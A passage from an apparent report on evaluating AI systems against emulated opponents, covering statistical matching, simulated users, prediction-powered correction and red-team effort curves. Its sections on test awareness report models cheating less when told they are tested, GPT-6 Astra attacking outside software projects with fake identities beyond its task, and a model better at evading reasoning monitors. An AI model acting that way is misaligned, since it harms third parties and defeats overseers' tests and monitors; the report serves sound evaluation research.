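Before the change, the emulator predicts the criminals' success rate perfectly, although it mostly uses the wrong method. After the change, its success rate is four times too high, and a bank that relied on it might drop a very effective defence. A match on outcomes is therefore good evidence only for the version of the system that the evaluators tested. To predict the effect of a change, the emulator must also match the actions that the change affects.

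Errors can also cancel out in an average. The simulated customers that Seshadri and colleagues tested erred in opposite directions on hard and moderately difficult tasks, so a benchmark with the right mix of tasks could show a perfect overall match. An evaluator who looked only at final results would miss these errors. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) makes a similar criticism of research on AI agents that negotiate for people, which has mostly measured the agreed price or profit, with less attention to the conversation.

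Small samples make both kinds of match too easy to achieve. If real attackers succeed in 10 of 50 attempts and the emulator in 18 of 50, the difference of 16 percentage points would not be statistically significant on a standard test. Evaluators should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then collect enough real cases to detect it.

### Expert judgement and held-out opponents

When no usable record of the real opponent exists, evaluators often ask experts whether the emulator seems realistic, as George Mason University did with an AI that played Russia. Experts can spot impossible or absurd behaviour, but they may approve of an emulator only because it matches what they already believe.

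If some real records exist, a blind comparison is better. The experts look at real and emulated records without labels and try to tell them apart. They would be right half the time by guessing. The test needs many records, because an expert who is right on 10 of 20 could have a true accuracy from about 27% to 73%.

Blind comparisons also connect to the total variation distance *d*, which limits how far an emulator can mislead about average scores. If a judge sees one record at a time and half of them are real, the best possible accuracy is

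(1 + *d*) / 2

If a judge is reliably right 60% of the time, *d* is therefore at least 0.2. But *d* may be above zero even when a judge does no better than chance, because a better judge might notice differences that this one missed.

Evaluators can also test whether a conclusion holds against held-out opponents. Carroll and colleagues did this in Overcooked by replacing their stand-in with real people. This can show that a result doesn't depend on one emulator's quirks, but it is much less informative if the held-out opponents come from the same source as the emulator. Two models trained on different halves of the same recordings will both miss any behavior absent from those recordings, and two scripts with the same list of actions will leave out the same attacks.

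### Language models as customers

Customer service is one of the easiest areas to check an emulator, because researchers can hire people to do what the simulated customers do. Zhou and colleagues compared people and language models on the same 165 benchmark tasks, both as customers and as judges of the agent's work. The models often gave more favourable ratings than people did. A language model can therefore inflate a result both as an easy customer and as a generous judge. The benchmark's automatic pass-or-fail score did not correct for this, because it missed much of the variation in outcomes and in the quality of the conversations.

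An emulator may also represent some people better than others. Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated customers were the least accurate substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A single accuracy figure for all participants would not have shown this difference. The agent being tested also failed in different ways with simulated customers than with people, so fixing the failures found in simulation might do little for real users.

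Comparisons between two versions of a product may be more reliable than absolute scores. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* describes an earlier system, AgentA/B, in which simulated users detected usability improvements between versions of an interface. Zhou and colleagues also value simulated users for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models, but they want separate tests with people before anyone makes claims about real users. The bank example shows that even a comparison can fail when the two versions differ in how they handle behaviour that the emulator gets wrong.

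### Whether the tested system notices the test

A language model may detect that a situation is artificial and behave differently, so an emulator that convinces human experts can still produce misleading results. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave better because it thinks it is being tested, or worse because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

Models have been able to recognise some tests for a while. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites research in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often identified the purpose of alignment tests from their transcripts. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports that its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5 often realised when it was being tested.

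*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for the same ability inside six models. It trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. For every model, the best probe scored above 0.7, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen real-use prompt over 70% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal activity therefore contains information that helps distinguish the two kinds of prompt, but a probe can't show whether the models act on it.

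An experiment can test whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being evaluated by changing only that belief. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, while cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But if they hold up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised could make it look far more honest than it would be in real use.

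Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raise the opposite possibility. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI gave OpenAI's model difficult cybersecurity exercises in a fully simulated environment. In some runs, the model went beyond its task and attacked outside software projects, for example by creating fake identities. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

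The model's reasoning often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If the model attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence about real use. However, in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting out of bounds. A model willing to attack whenever it believes a situation is fake could therefore do real damage by mistake. AISI was still investigating how much this belief affected GPT-6 Astra's actions.

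### Measuring how realistic a simulation is

AISI ran those simulations with Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic. A language model called the auditor plays the users and makes up the results of the tested system's actions. *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a "realism classifier", another language model that flags implausible behaviour by the auditor. This should make tests harder to recognise, but the classifier may miss clues that the tested system detects. Plausible behaviour may also be atypical. An auditor playing an unusually patient and polite thief might pass every realism check and still be a poor guide to how most thieves behave.

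Auditors can also rewind a conversation and try something else, for instance when the tested system has become suspicious. This helps them find failures, but final results that leave out the abandoned attempts no longer reflect how the system behaves on average.

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation based on 54,218 past coding tasks from the company's own staff. OpenAI removed the last turn of each conversation and had the new model produce it, while a language model simulated the responses of the software tools. OpenAI then showed another model the original and simulated versions and asked which was real. That model chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

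The judge was therefore right 57.4% of the time. The formula above doesn't apply directly, because comparing two versions side by side is easier than judging one alone. That accuracy still implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.08. Some of the difference may come from the tested model's style and not from the simulator, because other models had produced the original turns. A better judge might be right more often, so the true distance could be much larger than 0.08.

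The possibility of a test came up in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had shown signs of suspicion. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from cases in which Astra openly suspected a test.

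Other tests were easier to recognise. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given these rates and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that a low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports even more signs of test awareness in the newer GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's summary of its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). It also reports that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that, unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume that future Astra models always know when they are in a test.

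That goes further than the published rates, which for GPT-6 Astra ranged from under 10% to about half, depending on the test. But these rates count only suspicions that the model wrote down. GPT-6 Astra already wrote shorter and less informative reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, so evaluators can't safely assume that a model believes the test is real just because it doesn't mention suspicion. Experiments that change the model's belief, such as peralice's, don't depend on what it writes.

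### Correcting an average with a few real cases

Evaluators can use a small number of real results to correct a large emulated sample. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed a general method for combining a few real measurements with many model predictions. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies it to language models that answer surveys in place of people. The method also works for attacks if evaluators treat the emulator's result in each case as a prediction of what a person would achieve.

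Suppose an emulator attacks a system in 10,000 cases and succeeds in 4% of them. In another 200 cases, both the emulator and a person attack. The people succeed in 18 cases and the emulator in 10, and in 8 cases both succeed. The method adds the average error in the paired cases to the emulator's success rate in the large sample:

corrected rate = 4% + (9% − 5%) = 8%

The margin of error comes from both samples. In the paired cases, the person's result minus the emulator's is +1 in 10 cases, −1 in 2 cases and 0 in the other 188. The variance of this difference is 12/200 − 0.04², or 0.0584. The variance of the emulator's results in the large sample is 0.04 × 0.96, or 0.0384. The 95% margin is therefore

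1.96 × √(0.0584/200 + 0.0384/10,000) ≈ 0.034

The corrected estimate is 8%, plus or minus about 3.4 percentage points. The 200 human results alone give 9%, plus or minus about 4.0 points. Adding the 10,000 emulated attacks improves precision about as much as 77 more human attacks would.

The gain is small because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 paired cases. Running a million emulated attacks instead of 10,000 would narrow the margin by only about 0.02 points. What matters much more is whether the emulator and the people succeed in the same cases:

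| Cases in which both succeed | Corrected rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | ±2.7 points |
| 8 | 8% | ±3.4 points |
| 1 | 8% | ±5.0 points |
| People's results alone | 9% | ±4.0 points |

In the third row, the emulator succeeds as often as before but mostly in the wrong cases, and using it makes the estimate less precise than ignoring it. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the emulator a weight *λ* that depends on how well it predicts the real results:

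corrected rate = 9% + *λ* × (4% − 5%)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the emulator out. With 8 shared successes, the best weight is about 0.73, which gives an estimate of 8.3%, plus or minus 3.3 percentage points. With only one shared success, the best weight is close to zero.

Angelopoulos and colleagues' method makes no assumptions about how the prediction model works, but it requires the paired cases and the large sample to be random draws from the same population. *PERRY* (2025) explains that the model is used to supply missing results for real cases. If a language model generates the 10,000 scenarios as well as attacking them, the paired cases may not reveal its errors in the generated ones.

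Evaluators must also not tune the emulator on the same 200 cases they use to correct it, because its errors on those cases would then be unusually small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a way to use scarce data for both tuning and correction. The method divides the real cases into groups, trains a model on all but one group, measures that model's errors on the group left out, and repeats this for each group.

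The corrected rate describes people like those who took part in the paired cases. If those participants were students but the intended opponents are professional criminals, the method has corrected the emulator's results towards the wrong population.

The correction also can't support a worst-case claim, because it applies to an average. Angelopoulos and colleagues' method can estimate some other quantities, such as the loss that only 5% of cases exceed, but the worst possible attack may not appear in either sample. An attack that people manage in 1 in 1,000 cases would be missing from 200 paired cases about 82% of the time. The ten cases in which only people succeeded are probably the most useful data for a worst-case claim, since each may reveal a kind of attack that the emulator can't produce.

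### How much effort an attacker needs

Worst-case claims are easier to support if they apply only to attackers with limited resources. Evaluators can then measure how success grows with effort and how it varies across a population of attackers.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) uses effort in this way. In its example, a developer wants to argue that an AI assistant with safeguards keeps the expected large-scale harm below a set threshold. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-team members then try to get the assistant to fulfil them, and a curve for each member shows how many requests they got through in a given time. Finally, the developer adjusts the curves for defences that it tested separately, such as banning accounts, and extends them into a smooth trend.

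A curve like this is more informative than a single success rate, because readers can look up the success rate at the level of effort they consider realistic. But to estimate expected harm, the developer also needs to know how many people would try, how long they would persist and what they would do if they succeeded. A red team can't supply that information. The curve's shape also depends on whether the harmful requests are representative, and the total could obscure results for a few requests that matter far more than the rest.

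The trend becomes unreliable beyond the longest time that anyone in the red team spent. If 30 people each spend 40 hours attacking a safeguard, three of them might break it. If everyone has the same constant chance of success per hour, about 65% would succeed given 400 hours each (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If only those three have the necessary skill, the success rate stays at 10% however long the others continue. Both explanations fit the result after 40 hours, although records of when each person succeeded might help to distinguish them.

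Progress can also come in jumps, as it did late in Anthropic's public demonstration. Once someone shares a working method, everyone else may need almost no effort, as happened with the attack on KataGo. New tools such as GPT-Red can shift the whole effort curve. An adjustment for banned accounts will be too large if attackers can buy new ones cheaply. Developers therefore need to update the curve after release and treat it as out of date when a working attack becomes public.

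Testing a population of attackers helps account for differences in skill. If evaluators could draw 60 attackers at random from the intended population, they could be about 95% confident that the most successful one did better than at least 95% of that population. Up to 5% might still do more damage, which is up to 500 people if 10,000 try. Real red teams are not random samples, so evaluators usually can't make even this limited claim.

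Total effort doesn't fully describe a red team either. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measurement in red-teaming, compares 50 people who each spend an hour on many kinds of attack with five experts who each spend ten hours on one kind. Both teams spend 50 hours, but the larger team covers more kinds of attack, while the smaller one is better at finding attacks that would break a robust system. A curve from one team may therefore not predict well what the other would find.

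### What a report should state

Published reports often leave out basic facts about their tests. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers interviewed by Fortune (2026), said that GPT-6 Astra's system card did not give the number of test items in OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark. Without that number, readers can't calculate a margin of error.

A report also needs to give more than the tested model's name, because tests of the same model under different safeguards can lead to opposite conclusions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of access and distinguishes several versions of the model's safeguards. On one test of biological misuse, an early version without the outer layer of filters rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with full production safeguards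 had refused throughout.

For success rates, Stanford AIMS Lab follows Chouldechova and colleagues in recommending that evaluators state the counting rule and check both the judge and the test requests. For readers to judge a claim that rests on an emulator, a report should also include:

- the intended opponent, and whether the claim is about the worst case or the expected outcome;
- how the evaluators built the emulator, including the model version, its instructions and any records of real opponents;
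- what the emulator could see, how many attempts it had and whether it could learn from failures;
- the number of test cases, and how many were independent;
- any comparisons with real opponents, the number of real cases and the largest differences;
- how often the tested system showed signs of noticing the test, and whether the result changes without those cases;
- for an effort curve, who the attackers were, the longest time any of them spent and where the extrapolation begins;
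- how often the safeguards blocked harmless requests.

Evaluators can report less about a successful attack if they present it only as proof of a weakness. Readers need to know what access the attacker had, which version of the system it attacked and how the evaluators confirmed the success, but not whether the attacker behaved like a real opponent. If evaluators forecast real losses, they should report the full comparison with real opponents, or state next to the forecast that they had no such comparison.
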